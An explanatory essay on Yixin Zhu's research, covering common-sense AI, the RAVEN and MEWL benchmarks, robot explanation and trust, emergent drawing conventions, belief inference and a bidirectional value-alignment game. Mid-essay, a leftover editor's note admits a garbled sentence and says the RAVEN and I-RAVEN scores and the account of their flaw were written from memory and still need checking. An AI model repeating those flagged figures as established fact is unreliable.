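# Yixin Zhu on bidirectional human-robot value alignment and machine personality

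## Yixin Zhu's career and the case for machines with common sense

Yixin Zhu (朱毅鑫) is a computer scientist at Peking University who builds AI systems and tests them with methods from cognitive science, the study of how people perceive, reason and learn. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 2018 under Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who remains a frequent co-author. Peking University lists him as an assistant professor of psychology, assistant to the dean of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and executive director of a centre for computational cognition and common-sense reasoning. He also directs the CoRe Lab, which studies abstract, visual and interactive reasoning. Many of his co-authors work at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which Song-Chun Zhu heads, though Yixin Zhu's university profile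 lists no post there. The courses on his *Teaching* page include one on language models and alignment, taught with Yaodong Yang, and a newer one called "Cognitive Boundaries of AI".

Value alignment and theory of mind connect this work with AI alignment. Value alignment means making a machine pursue what people want. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), by Luyao Yuan, Xiaofeng Gao and colleagues, describes an experiment in which robots infer a person's priorities during a task. It uses the term more narrowly, to mean that the robots and their user come to agree on how much each goal of the task matters. Theory of mind is the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends. A robot needs some version of it to guess which goal its user cares about most.

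Zhu has said a little in his own voice about what AI should become. In *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, a BIGAI article about the 2022 experiment, he objects to what he calls the "passive machine–active user" approach to explaining AI, in which the user has to work out what the machine is doing and nothing the user learns changes what it does next. He says an owner can correct Alexa, "but it will make the same error the next time you use it", and a Roomba vacuum cleaner does not understand someone who tries to stop it from going where it should not. He says such failures keep AI out of people's homes. The article includes a remark about avoiding the dystopias of science fiction, but it is Yuan's. Zhu does not talk about danger there, so his views on risk have to be inferred from his papers.

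### What is "dark" in a picture

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) made an earlier and more general version of the Roomba complaint in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, a long twelve-author review in the journal *Engineering*. They argued that AI lacked common sense because researchers had set it the wrong kind of task. Computer vision researchers had mostly worked on identifying what is in an image and where. A person looking at a photograph of a kitchen also infers things that are not in the pixels, such as that water is about to come out of the kettle, or that someone stood the ketchup bottle on its head so that gravity would pull the ketchup toward the cap. If a dog in the picture seems to hover, the person concludes that there is a glass table underneath.

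Zhu and his co-authors borrowed the term "dark" from cosmology, where unseen matter explains how the visible universe moves. In their usage, a thing or relationship is darker the more unseen common sense an observer needs, beyond shape and appearance, to recognise it. A human face is near the visible end of this scale. Chairs are darker because they look so different from one another, and the water inside a closed kettle is completely dark.

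They named five domains of such knowledge. They consider causality, knowing what brings about what, the basis of the other four. Physics means a rough everyday understanding, such as seeing that a stack of blocks will topple. The psychologists they cite model it as a mental simulation that a person runs several times with slightly different guesses about the blocks, judging the stack stable if it stays standing in most runs. Functionality is what an object can be used for. Intent is what an agent is trying to do, which an observer can infer by asking which goal would make sense of the agent's movements.

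Utility, the last of the five, is how much an agent prefers one outcome to another, and it leads most directly to value alignment. If people choose roughly what is best for them, a machine can infer their preferences from their choices. In one of the group's earlier studies, a program estimated which forces on the body people found comfortable from the chairs they chose to sit on. The researchers openly state that this inference depends on a large assumption, that the people observed choose nearly optimally and do not deceive or pretend. If someone chooses badly or pretends, the method will infer the wrong preference.

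The authors therefore recommended "small data for big tasks", in which a single system handles many tasks after little training. They described the AI of their day as the reverse, "big data for small tasks", in which a huge collection of labelled examples trains a classifier to do one narrow thing. Their argument relies on dark knowledge changing less from place to place than appearances do. Kettles come in many shapes, but pouring works the same way in every kitchen, so a system that has grasped pouring should need few examples of kettles.

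A 2015 study by Yixin Zhu, Yibiao Zhao and Song-Chun Zhu best illustrates the case for machines with common sense. A program was shown one person choosing a hammer and cracking a nut with it. From the recorded motion and the tool's 3D shape, it estimated physical quantities such as material, volume and area of contact, then used them to derive others, such as the force of the blow. When it had to pick a tool for the same job from a table of unrelated objects, it chose a wooden table leg, because it was searching for something a hand could grip and swing hard enough. A program that had only learned what hammers look like would have had no basis for choosing. The program also output where the hand should hold the leg, which part should hit the nut, and the sequence of poses in the swing.

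This is a nice result, but it is one program for one family of problems. The chair study and the studies of where pedestrians are heading used other programs. The 2020 review makes a good case that each kind of dark knowledge helps with some task, but it does not present the single system with all five kinds that Zhu and his coauthors call for. They say they are pointing to neglected paths and do not claim to have the solution.

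### Has scale overtaken the argument?

The argument is harder to defend in 2026 because developers kept using big data, at a far larger scale, and achieved much of what Zhu and his co-authors wanted. One language model can now handle many tasks and pick up a new one from a few examples in its prompt. That looks a lot like small data for big tasks, and nobody had to build in physics or intent by hand. On this view, a large enough network acquires common sense as it learns to predict text and images, and Zhu and his co-authors mistook a shortage of data and computing power in 2020 for a flaw in the approach.

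The authors can answer that they proposed to judge an agent by whether it can do the same task with different objects in a different environment, and whether it adapts quickly to new tasks, rather than by success at a task. A model might do well on many benchmarks and still fail that test. They can also point out that a child learns to do this from a tiny fraction of the data. The second reply seems weaker to me if the concern is usefulness, because it shows that machines and children learn differently but not whether the machine ends up lacking anything.

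[Correction for the editor: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "This second reply is weaker: it shows that machines and children learn differently, which leaves open whether the machine lacks anything in the end." Also, the RAVEN and I-RAVEN scores and the account of the flaw below come from memory, not from the supplied pages, and need checking. Delete this note.]

Song-Chun Zhu, at least, has not changed his position. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that in January 2025 he urged China to pursue "small data" and models of human cognition alongside large language models.

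### Matrix puzzles

The group's own tests offer some evidence on this dispute. In 2019, Chi Zhang and colleagues, including Yixin Zhu, released RAVEN, a large set of matrix puzzles in the format of John C. Raven's classic intelligence test. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing. The solver must work out the rules along the rows, such as adding one triangle each time, and pick the missing figure from eight candidates. A program samples each puzzle's description from a grammar of layouts, objects and attributes, and a rendering engine draws it, so every puzzle comes with a record of its structure. People solved about 84% of the puzzles and the best neural network solved about 60%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

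The answer options were flawed because the program made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one. If the right answer is a large dark triangle, the others might be a small dark triangle, a large pale triangle and a large dark square, so a network can find the right answer without looking at the grid by choosing the most common size, shade and shape. Sheng Hu and colleagues showed in 2021 that networks which saw only the options scored far above chance. Their corrected set, I-RAVEN, balances the options so that no attribute value is in the majority, and on it such networks do no better than guessing. All these scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small networks trained on the puzzles themselves, but the flaw still shows that a high score on a reasoning test need not come from reasoning.

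### New words from ambiguous scenes

*MEWL* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests a skill that toddlers have, working out what new words mean from the scenes they describe. A child who hears "daxy tufa" for a green cylinder and "hally tufa" for a magenta one can work out that "daxy" means green. Each MEWL problem shows six computer-drawn scenes with invented words, then a seventh scene with five possible descriptions. One scene is rarely enough to settle a word's meaning. If "cyan cube dax red sphere" describes a cube that is both left of the sphere and in front of it, "dax" could mean either until another scene rules one out. Other problems involve counting, or a pointing hand that shows which object the speaker means.

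The 217 people whose answers counted averaged 73.7%. The best vision-language model, a small open version of Flamingo, scored 41.0%, and guessing gives 20%. Two text-only models did better with exact captions in place of the images. BERT scored 68.3% after training on the task, and GPT-3.5 scored 63.1%. Jiang and colleagues rightly discount these results, because the captions already isolated the relevant features, which left the models a task closer to translation.

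Those models are long out of date. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on five newer ones, including Gemini-2.5 Flash. They criticise MEWL for recombining familiar shapes and colours, and drew 90 objects of their own, a third of them wholly new. The models could often use an invented name after one example. They did so less readily when the object already had a name, as when a chair was called a "blomwich", and they applied new names to altered objects when people did not. The difficulty with renaming familiar objects is hard to count as a plain failure, since children also hesitate to give a familiar thing a second name.

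### Carrying a causal structure to a new room

The closest test of the 2020 standard comes from the group itself. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), with both Zhus as senior authors, tested four language models in a virtual escape room with seven levers and a door. The player has 30 attempts to find all three solutions, and in each attempt pushes two levers and tries the door. In some rooms one lever unlocks three others; in the rest, any of three levers unlocks the same fourth. A later room moves and recolours the levers but keeps the structure. The human results come from a 2018 study by Mark Edmonds and colleagues.

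| Player | Average attempts without an earlier room | With an earlier room | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33% fewer |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19% fewer |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | 18% fewer, not significant |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 10% fewer, not significant |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 11% more, not significant |

Both sides can cite these results. Working from text, three of the four models needed significantly fewer attempts than people in their first room, and Gemini found every solution every time, while the human success rate was 65%. But people who had encountered the structure before found their first solution in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0, and no model improved significantly at that point. Gemini improved at the second solution, which took it 1.1 attempts instead of 3.3. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models must orient themselves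 in a new room before they can use what they know, and they call the gap with humans qualitative.

That seems too strong. The people had played an earlier room, while the models only read a list of its solutions, so some of the human gain may come from practice with the game. Knowing the structure also doesn't reveal which lever comes first in a new room. It helps most once one solution is known, because the player then knows which lever to keep and which to swap, and Gemini became almost perfect at that stage. Gemini also needed only 4.8 attempts to find its first solution without help, which left little room to improve.

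The results with images are better evidence for the 2020 argument because that argument was about vision. When GPT-5.2 played from pictures alone, its success rate fell from 100% to 39% in one kind of room and from 67% to 10% in the other. Gemini still solved every room from pictures, though it needed slightly more attempts, so not everything that learns from big data has this weakness.

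## How robots explain themselves and how agents come to understand each other

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a robot to open medicine bottles, then tested which explanations of its actions made people trust it. The robot learned from recordings of touch as well as movement, because the push or squeeze that releases a safety cap is hard to see. Yixin Zhu, then a postdoctoral researcher in Song-Chun Zhu's UCLA laboratory, was a corresponding author with Song-Chun Zhu and the doctoral student Mark Edmonds. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the study as part of a programme on explainable AI, according to UCLA Samueli's *In Robots We Trust?* (2019).

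### Opening the bottle

Demonstrators wore a glove with 26 force sensors and 15 motion sensors. Edmonds and colleagues recorded 64 bottle openings: 29 with an ordinary cap, 23 with a push-and-twist cap, and 12 with a lid that opens only if pinched at the right points.

The robot could not copy these recordings directly because its gripper is not a hand. The data describes a human grip with 80 numbers, while the robot supplies four: the position of its gripper and three measurements of force. So the researchers trained one neural network to compress the human readings into eight numbers, and another to translate the robot's four readings into the same eight. A robot grip counts as equivalent to a human grip if it has the same effect on the cap. A third network uses the eight numbers and the current action to predict what the demonstrator would have done next. The researchers call this system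 the haptic model ("haptic" means related to touch). The model has no memory beyond the current action, so it can lose track of which step it has reached in a long task.

They used a grammar to model the order of the steps. Each demonstration becomes a sentence whose words are actions such as "grasp", "push" and "twist", and an algorithm searches for rules that could have produced all 64 sentences. Some rules break the task into parts, and others assign probabilities to alternatives, such as pushing or pinching after a grasp. The algorithm looks for a grammar G with a high probability given the demonstrations X, p(G | X), which is proportional to p(G) × p(X | G). Smaller grammars have a higher p(G), so an extra rule improves the score only if it makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable. Used alone as a planner, the grammar produces sensible sequences but doesn't use the force readings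 from the gripper.

Before each action, a parser (a program that works out how a sentence fits a grammar) looks for the most probable next action, given the grammar, the actions so far and the current touch readings. In a small worked example, the grammar alone gives "push" a 60% chance after "grasp" and "pinch" 40%. The touch readings match "pinch" better, so its combined score is about twice that of "push" (0.119 against 0.060). An action that the grammar doesn't allow scores zero, however well it matches the touch readings.

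The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times with each version of the system. Two of the bottles were new to it, one with an ordinary cap and one with a push-and-twist cap of a different size and shape. Combining the grammar and the haptic model worked best on every bottle. The paper shows the success rates in a bar chart and gives no percentages in its text. Across all five bottles, the combination beat the grammar alone (p = 0.0015) and the haptic model alone (p < 0.001), which did about equally well (p = 0.72). The grammar was slightly ahead on the ordinary cap and held up on the new bottles, where the haptic model got much worse. The haptic model was ahead on the pinch cap, where the important information comes from touch.

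Learning this from 64 examples fits the 2020 call for small data, but the researchers helped the robot a good deal by designing every basic action in advance and assuming that each human action has a robot equivalent. They acknowledge that the grammar can put known actions into a new order but does not let the robot discover new ones.

### Which explanations people trusted

For the second half of the study, Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 UCLA students and excluded 13 who failed a check that they understood the display of touch. The other 150 formed five groups of 30. Everyone watched the same two videos, one in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw the grammar's plan unfold step by step beside the video, a third saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force rose, and a fourth saw both displays.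 The last group read a short summary at the end, for instance that the key actions were pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times.

The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Afterwards they watched a new attempt in segments, with no explanation given to anyone, and predicted the robot's next action from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

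| Explanation | Average trust rating | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Touch display | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Step-by-step plan | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Plan and touch display | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Showing people the robot's plan, with or without the touch display, raised trust significantly compared with both no explanation and the written summary. The touch display alone did not, even though the robot needs touch to open the hardest bottle. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a system that earn trust need not be the parts that make it perform well, and they advise roboticists to build for both trust and performance.

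The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. People who saw the plan gave higher ratings than people who saw the touch display, but not significantly, so the study did not show directly that one explanation is better than the other. The significant differences in trust have p-values from 0.019 to 0.030, and a strict correction for comparing ten pairs of groups would lower the threshold to 0.005. The prediction results are stronger, since both groups that saw the plan did better than the group with no explanation, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.004.

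The written summary's poor result is also hard to interpret. The researchers point out that the summary was less detailed than the plan and came only at the end. They wrote it by hand from the robot's plan. Grossman's *What would make you trust a robot?*, an article for the news site Inverse, treats the result as a judgment on written explanations in general, but a running commentary in words might have done as well as the diagram.

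### Whether the trust is deserved

Trust ratings measure what people believe about a robot, and those beliefs can be wrong. Every group watched the same videos, so the differences between their ratings, including the roughly ten points added by the plan display, cannot reflect the robot's skill.

That need not be a mistake, because the students without an explanation may have rated the robot too low, and the plan may have revealed an ability they had missed. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare the ratings with the robot's real success rate, or show people a good robot and a bad one and see whether the explanation helped to tell them apart. The prediction test comes closer to answering this, since people could get the answers wrong and the plan helped them get more right. But the attempt in that test always succeeded, so nobody had to predict a failure, and misplaced trust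 does harm when the robot fails. No group saw a false explanation, either. The display showed the planner's actual decisions, but an invented plan that looked equally orderly might have raised the ratings just as much.

The team treated prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, presuming that people trust what they can predict. The results for the written summary count against this assumption, because its readers predicted significantly better than people with no explanation (p = 0.036) but gave the lowest average trust rating of the five groups. (UCLA Samueli wrongly reported that the group without an explanation gave the lowest rating.) *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) is more cautious, making calibrated trust the goal and recommending that a rating scale be combined with a measure of behaviour, such as whether people rely on the robot. The students in the bottle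 study only watched videos, so they never had to decide whether to rely on the robot.

Members of the team have made modest claims about the result. Hongjing Lu, a psychologist and co-author, told Grossman that the team had started with the earliest stage of trust, in which people come to see a machine as competent and predictable. Edmonds and Yixin Zhu wrote in Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves* that a challenging step remains, from "I trust the robot to do X" to "I trust the robot".

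### Drawings that turn into symbols

The students could watch the robot but not respond to it, whereas the 2022 value-alignment experiment let users respond to the robots' plans. In *Emergent Graphical Conventions in a Visual Communication Game*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2021), with Yixin Zhu as last author, studied communication in which both sides adapt, although both players were neural networks. They wanted to reproduce how people simplify their sketches over repeated rounds of a drawing game. A player who has to convey "rooster" starts by drawing a recognisable bird, and after enough rounds needs to draw only the crown.

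In the game, a sender sees a photograph and a receiver sees three others, one of which shows the same kind of object. The sender draws five strokes on a shared canvas. The receiver then either picks a photograph or waits for five more strokes, up to seven times. Both players earn 1 for a right answer and lose 1 for a wrong one, and each further step shrinks the reward or penalty by 15%. The receiver compares the canvas with the three photographs and with the canvas from one step earlier. If the drawing resembles its earlier version more than any photograph, the receiver will probably wait. The sender therefore does better by drawing the most informative strokes first.

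Qiu and colleagues trained the players on 30 object categories and compared the full game with versions that each removed one feature. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Version of the game | Familiar photographs | New photographs, familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | 98.1% (1.0) | 70.4% (2.4) | 39.4% (3.8) |
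| Receiver must see the whole drawing | 86.3% (7) | 67.9% (7) | 38.4% (7) |
| Sender cannot change its style | 99.6% (2.4) | 71.8% (3.8) | 45.4% (4.8) |
| Only one step of drawing | 22.9% (1) | 14.1% (1) | 9.6% (1) |
| Fixed style and whole drawing | 99.5% (7) | 76.8% (7) | 48.0% (7) |

In the full game, five strokes became enough for almost every familiar photograph. Drawings of rabbits converged on the long ears, and drawings of giraffes on a tall vertical stroke for the neck, even when the giraffe in the photograph had lowered its head. The players took nearly four steps when they faced a new category, which Qiu and colleagues compare to people going back to more lifelike drawing when they have no agreed symbol. But the success rate for new categories is weak. Qiu and colleagues put chance at 25%, counting waiting as a fourth option, but a receiver that picked one of the three photographs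 at random would be right a third of the time.

They measured three properties of the drawings. Iconicity is resemblance to the object, which they judged by how well the players performed on new photographs. It was highest when the sender kept its original style. Symbolicity is how easily a newcomer can sort the drawings by category. To measure it, they retrained the last layer of an image-recognition network on 70% of the final drawings and tested it on the rest. Drawings from the full game were the easiest to classify, easier even than the original photographs.

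Semanticity, the third property, means that similar things get similar drawings, so a drawing of a cow looks more like one of a deer than one of a burger. The measure is the correlation between distances among the drawings and distances among the category names in a standard model of word meaning. Qiu and colleagues write that the full game preserves semanticity better than the unchanged drawings do, but their own figures are 0.43 for the full game and 0.55 for the unchanged drawings. The full game had the highest average among the versions in which something evolved, so the players seem to have lost some of this structure but kept a good part of it.

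All the readers in these tests were networks, so the results don't show whether a person could follow the finished code. *Visual resemblance and communicative context constrain the emergence of graphical conventions* (2021) describes a human version of the game in which outsiders had to identify objects from drawings made either by a single pair of players or by many different pairs. A similar test on the networks' drawings would show whether two machines that learn to communicate efficiently also become harder for people to understand. The senders also had a head start, because Qiu and colleagues had already trained them to sketch and chose only categories that they drew well.

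### Inferring what other people believe

People also unintentionally reveal what they know by where they look. In *Learning Triadic Belief Dynamics in Nonverbal Communication from Videos*, Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2021) tried to infer beliefs from such signs. In one scene, a man puts a teddy bear on a desk and leaves the room, and someone else hides it in a bag. To follow the story, a viewer has to know that the man still believes the bear is on the desk, and that the other person knows he believes it.

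Their program keeps five records of where things are, called "five minds". Two hold what each person believes, two hold what each thinks the other believes, and the fifth holds what they openly share. The shared record avoids an endless chain of "I know that you know that I know", which people rarely follow beyond a level or two. From gaze, posture and hand position, the program infers whether the two people are ignoring each other, whether one is following the other's attention, or whether they are knowingly attending to the same thing. It uses the result to predict when a belief appears, changes or disappears.

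Fan and colleagues tested the program on part of a set of 88 videos, 40 of which contain a false belief about an object and 13 a false belief about someone's belief. The program averaged 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed changes and false alarms, compared with 0.244 for the best conventional neural network and 0.102 for random labels. It scored lowest, at 0.299, on what the two people share. This is a real improvement on a hard task, but a robot that relied on the program would often be wrong about what people know. The result on video summaries is more encouraging. When 33 people were asked to choose the best set of still frames for a video, they significantly preferred frames from moments when the program detected a change of belief over frames picked by three existing methods.

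Language models can now answer questions about false beliefs in written stories without any of this machinery. As part of the same research programme, Wang and colleagues compared the social intelligence of people and models in 2024, but the models of that year are long out of date. Some newer criticism also relies on outdated evidence. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) repeats the objection that models often pass these tests by using shallow shortcuts that fail on altered or more realistic stories, but it supports this with studies from 2023.

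Its own experiments are more informative about what models lack. They use inverse planning, which infers the beliefs and desires that would make someone's actions sensible. A language model proposes possible beliefs and actions, and a separate calculation finds which are most probable. Smaller models gained the most, which fits the idea that larger models already do more of the inference unaided, though it does not establish how they do it. The bottle-opening robot similarly combined a learned model that offered possibilities with an explicit structure that constrained them.

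A single test score, high or low, is limited evidence of a model's social intelligence. *SocialArena* (2026) describes the existing tests as fragmented, since each typically covers one or a few abilities, such as inferring an intention or spotting a false belief, within a particular scenario. A model that does well on false-belief stories may still misjudge how to settle a quarrel. Users judge social intelligence by their impressions. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), participants associated it with abilities that included giving well-structured, easily digestible answers, which requires no insight into anyone's beliefs. Two participants said that no AI agent could be socially intelligent, because it lacks real feeling or understanding. The study recommends that researchers separate what an agent reliably does from the social intelligence that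 users attribute to it. The trust ratings in the bottle experiment could not separate the two.

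## Robots that infer a person's priorities during a task

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* centres on the Scout Exploration Game, a computer game in which one person guides three simulated robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts have to get from the bottom right corner to the top left. A tile's contents stay hidden until a scout comes near. On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate devices that may be bombs, explore new tiles and collect gold. These goals conflict because, for example, a detour for gold takes extra time.

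The right trade-off depends on the value function, a set of four weights that sum to 1 and represent the importance of each goal. The researchers wrote seven value functions. Four have one dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and the last gives weight to every goal except resources. Each player receives one at random as a mission. The scouts never see it and start with a weight of 0.25 for every goal.

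In each round the scouts work out which plan would score best under their current estimate of the weights, and each scout proposes its part of that plan. The player accepts or rejects each proposal, and the scouts revise their estimate. If the player accepts a scout's proposal, the scout follows it as far as the terrain allows. If the player rejects it, the scout makes a new plan from the revised weights and acts on it without asking again, so that the player can't control the scouts by rejecting plans until the right one comes up.

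The team had the scouts propose the plan that currently looks best, rather than the one that would teach them the most. The plans that teach the most are usually the ones the scouts are least sure of, and players might find them erratic. Proposing the plan that looks best also shows the player what the scouts have inferred. If the mission is about bombs and all three proposals ignore the bombs, the player can see what has gone wrong.

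Yuan, Gao and Zilong Zheng shared first authorship. According to the paper, Yixin Zhu helped design the human study, check the data processing and write the manuscript. Science and Technology Daily's *Fostering Robots' Value Alignment with Humans* (2022) attributed the research to a team led by Song-Chun Zhu, who set its direction. The article on BIGAI's site opens with the same attribution, but the "Prof. Zhu" it later quotes is Yixin Zhu.

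### What "bidirectional" means

In *Communicative Learning*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the study, Yuan (2022) distinguishes the player's true weights, the scouts' estimate of those weights, and the player's estimate of what the scouts believe. Alignment means that the scouts' estimate approaches the true weights while the player's estimate approaches what the scouts actually believe. The experimenters set the true weights, and the player cannot change them. The scouts have no priorities of their own, so the two sides do not compromise, and the scouts have no motive to mislead the player.

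Other researchers have since used "bidirectional" more broadly. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a review of over 400 papers by Shen and colleagues, criticises the view of alignment as a static, one-way process of fitting AI systems' objectives to people's. Their position paper, *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, adds a second direction, "aligning humans with AI", meaning helping people and societies adapt to the technology. The players adapted only by learning what the scouts believed. This narrow kind of adaptation makes the result easier to judge, because if people's priorities could shift towards whatever the machine was already doing, growing agreement would not show that the machine had learned anything.

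The 2022 paper contrasts its approach with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses recordings of an expert at work to infer the reward the expert seems to be pursuing. Someone has to collect the recordings beforehand, which can be expensive or impossible in medical and military settings, and the expert never finds out what the machine has inferred. The scouts get no demonstrations and instead learn from about 16 rounds of the player's yes-or-no replies to their proposals.

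Earlier work had already described robots that expect a person to teach them. *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced the learning rule the scouts use, and cites a similar model of human-robot teams by Fisac and colleagues. That model assumed that the person already knew the robot's value function, whereas the player in the scout game has to work it out with help from the explanations.

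### From a reply to new weights

The scouts need a model of how people reply. Each plan has four predicted results, one for each goal, which the paper calls its features. Let θ be the estimated weights, f the features when the team's plan includes a scout's proposal, and f′ the features when it does not. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the overall value, θ·f. The probability that the player accepts is then

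p = exp(β₁ θ·f) / [exp(β₁ θ·f) + exp(β₁ θ·f′)]

A proposal that makes no difference to the overall value has a probability of 0.5, and the probability rises towards 1 as the proposal gets better. The constant β₁ describes how consistent the player is. The player chooses at random when β₁ is zero and almost always picks the better option when it is high.

The basic update, which the paper calls level 1, treats a reply as a judgement of the plan. The scouts shift the weights to make the reply more probable. With a learning rate η, an acceptance adds ηβ₁(1 − p)(f − f′) to the weights, and a rejection subtracts ηβ₁p(f − f′). The less the scouts expected a reply, the more it therefore changes the weights. The scouts add up the shifts from all three proposals and, if necessary, adjust the result to keep the weights positive and their sum at 1.

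In an invented example, a single scout proposes a plan with the features (1, 3, 2, 0) for time, devices, exploration and resources. Without the plan, the features are (2, 1, 2, 1), so the plan gives up some time and gold to investigate more devices. With every weight at 0.25, both options are worth 1.5, so the probability of acceptance is 0.5. If the player accepts, β₁ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights shift by 0.1 × 0.5 × (−1, 2, 0, −1) to (0.20, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20).

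Level 2 also considers why the player gave this reply and not another. People imply things by what they leave unsaid: someone who asks for warm coffee presumably does not want it hot, or they would have said so. In the same way, a player who wants to teach the scouts will choose the reply that brings their estimate closest to the truth. Let g(m) be the direction in which reply m pushes the weights at level 1. The scouts assume that the player chooses m with a probability proportional to

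exp(−β₂ × distance²)

where the distance is between the weights that m would produce and the true weights. A high β₂ describes a player who almost always picks the most instructive reply. The scouts then add a second shift, 2β₂η²(g(m) − ḡ), where ḡ is the average of g over all the possible replies, weighted by these probabilities.

The scouts do not know the true weights, so they use the result of level 1 instead. In the example, that result is (0.20, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20), while a rejection would have produced (0.30, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30). The squared distance between the two results is 0.06. With β₂ at 10, a player who was teaching would have accepted with probability of about 0.65. The second shift is about (−0.07, 0.14, 0, −0.07), which brings the weights to about (0.13, 0.49, 0.25, 0.13).

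One click has almost doubled the weight on devices. With these settings, the scout shifts its weights 2.4 times as far as it would at level 1, which saves time if the player chose carefully but magnifies the mistake if they misclicked. With one scout, level 2 can only lengthen the step, because acceptance and rejection push the weights in exactly opposite directions. With three scouts, the replies can combine in eight ways, so level 2 can also change the step's direction by giving some replies more influence than others.

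### What happened when students played

The players were psychology students at two Californian universities, who played in a web browser because of the pandemic. Excluding 19 who failed attention checks left 148, and removing statistical outliers left 135, with 45 in each of three groups. One group saw only the proposals. Another also saw a brief reason, such as that a path was in the top 1% of those sampled for saving time. The third saw the proposals, the brief reason and a full explanation, which described the drawbacks of each proposal and how the scouts' weights were changing. The system adapted its explanations to the players' satisfaction ratings and shortened messages it had already given.

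The researchers measured accuracy with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four goals make six pairs. The score is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average about 0.

| Group | Scouts' accuracy about the player's weights | When the player's estimate of the scouts settled | Average playing time |
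|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | about 0.2 | No improvement | 20.8 minutes |
| Brief explanation | about 0.4 | 75% of the way through | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | about 0.5 | Halfway through | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts' accuracy stabilized a quarter of the way through the game. By then, scouts in the two groups with explanations were significantly more accurate, and they remained more accurate until the end. Accuracy did not differ significantly between brief and full explanations.

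These scores are fairly modest. Without ties, a score of 0.5 means that the scouts ordered 75% of the pairs correctly, and 0.2 means 60%, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. This is probably the basis for the paper's statement that all the groups' scouts correctly ranked "at least 60% of goals' importance". The scores somewhat understate the scouts' accuracy, because some missions rate two goals as equal and a strict ranking then cannot reach 1. But the measure ignores how large the weights are. Scouts that had the order right but put time only slightly ahead of the other goals would get a perfect score even if the player cared about almost nothing but time, and they might still stop for gold too often.

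The players' accuracy about the scouts depended more on the kind of explanation. Without one, players understood the scouts no better after about 15 rounds of proposals than at the beginning (p = 0.776). From halfway through, the full-explanation group was clearly ahead of the proposal-only group (p < 0.001). Its lead over the brief-explanation group was less certain (p-values between 0.019 and 0.031) and would not remain significant after a strict correction for comparing three pairs of groups. The full explanations also described the scouts' changing weights, which is close to what the players had to estimate, so that group may have scored better partly because they had read this information on the screen.

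Surprisingly, players who understood the scouts better did not teach them significantly better. The researchers suggest that the players may have had no attention left for the extra detail, or that accepting and rejecting are such coarse replies that a rough understanding is enough to choose well. Full explanations took almost ten minutes longer than brief ones, so a designer who only wanted the scouts to learn could reasonably choose the brief version.

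Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, although showing people a robot's plan had raised trust in the 2019 bottle study. The researchers point out that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so players in every group had little reason to distrust them.

### Which part of the system did the work?

The paper concludes that people and robots can reach mutual understanding in real time, and it attributes this to both the explanations and the scouts' theory of mind. The experiment supports the role of explanations. All three groups played with the same learning algorithm, so the groups with explanations must have done better because those players gave more useful replies. But because the algorithm was the same, the experiment cannot show whether level 2 helped. Neither the article nor the thesis chapter compares scouts that use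 level 2 with scouts that stop at level 1.

The best evidence for level 2 comes from the 2021 paper, which tested it on another task. People taught two programs which squares of a small grid were good or bad by repeatedly choosing the most helpful of ten arrows. One program took the choices at face value, while the other assumed they were chosen to teach. The second program learned significantly more on every map. It gained nothing from a teacher that picked arrows at random, and Yuan and colleagues think it inferred too much from the examples.

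In the scout game, level 2 assumes that players know how their replies will change the scouts' estimate, but players who saw only proposals never worked out what that estimate was. Their scouts may have been inaccurate partly because they treated replies as lessons when the players weren't trying to teach. If so, scouts limited to level 1 might have done better in that group, and explanations would help partly by making the level-2 assumption true.

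Another weakness is that the researchers removed 13 players as outliers based on their alignment scores, which are what the study measures. Seven of the 13 came from the full-explanation group. If most of those seven had low scores, removing them made full explanations look better. The team put its data and code in a public archive, so anyone can check this.

The researchers also left to future work whether better alignment improves the team's performance, although the game keeps a score weighted by the player's mission. Scouts with a better estimate of the player's priorities should make better choices, but the gain would be small on a map where they rarely have to trade one goal for another. The researchers note that planning for the scouts is about as complex as chess, but the priorities to be inferred are much simpler, just four weights on goals that the designers had already chosen.

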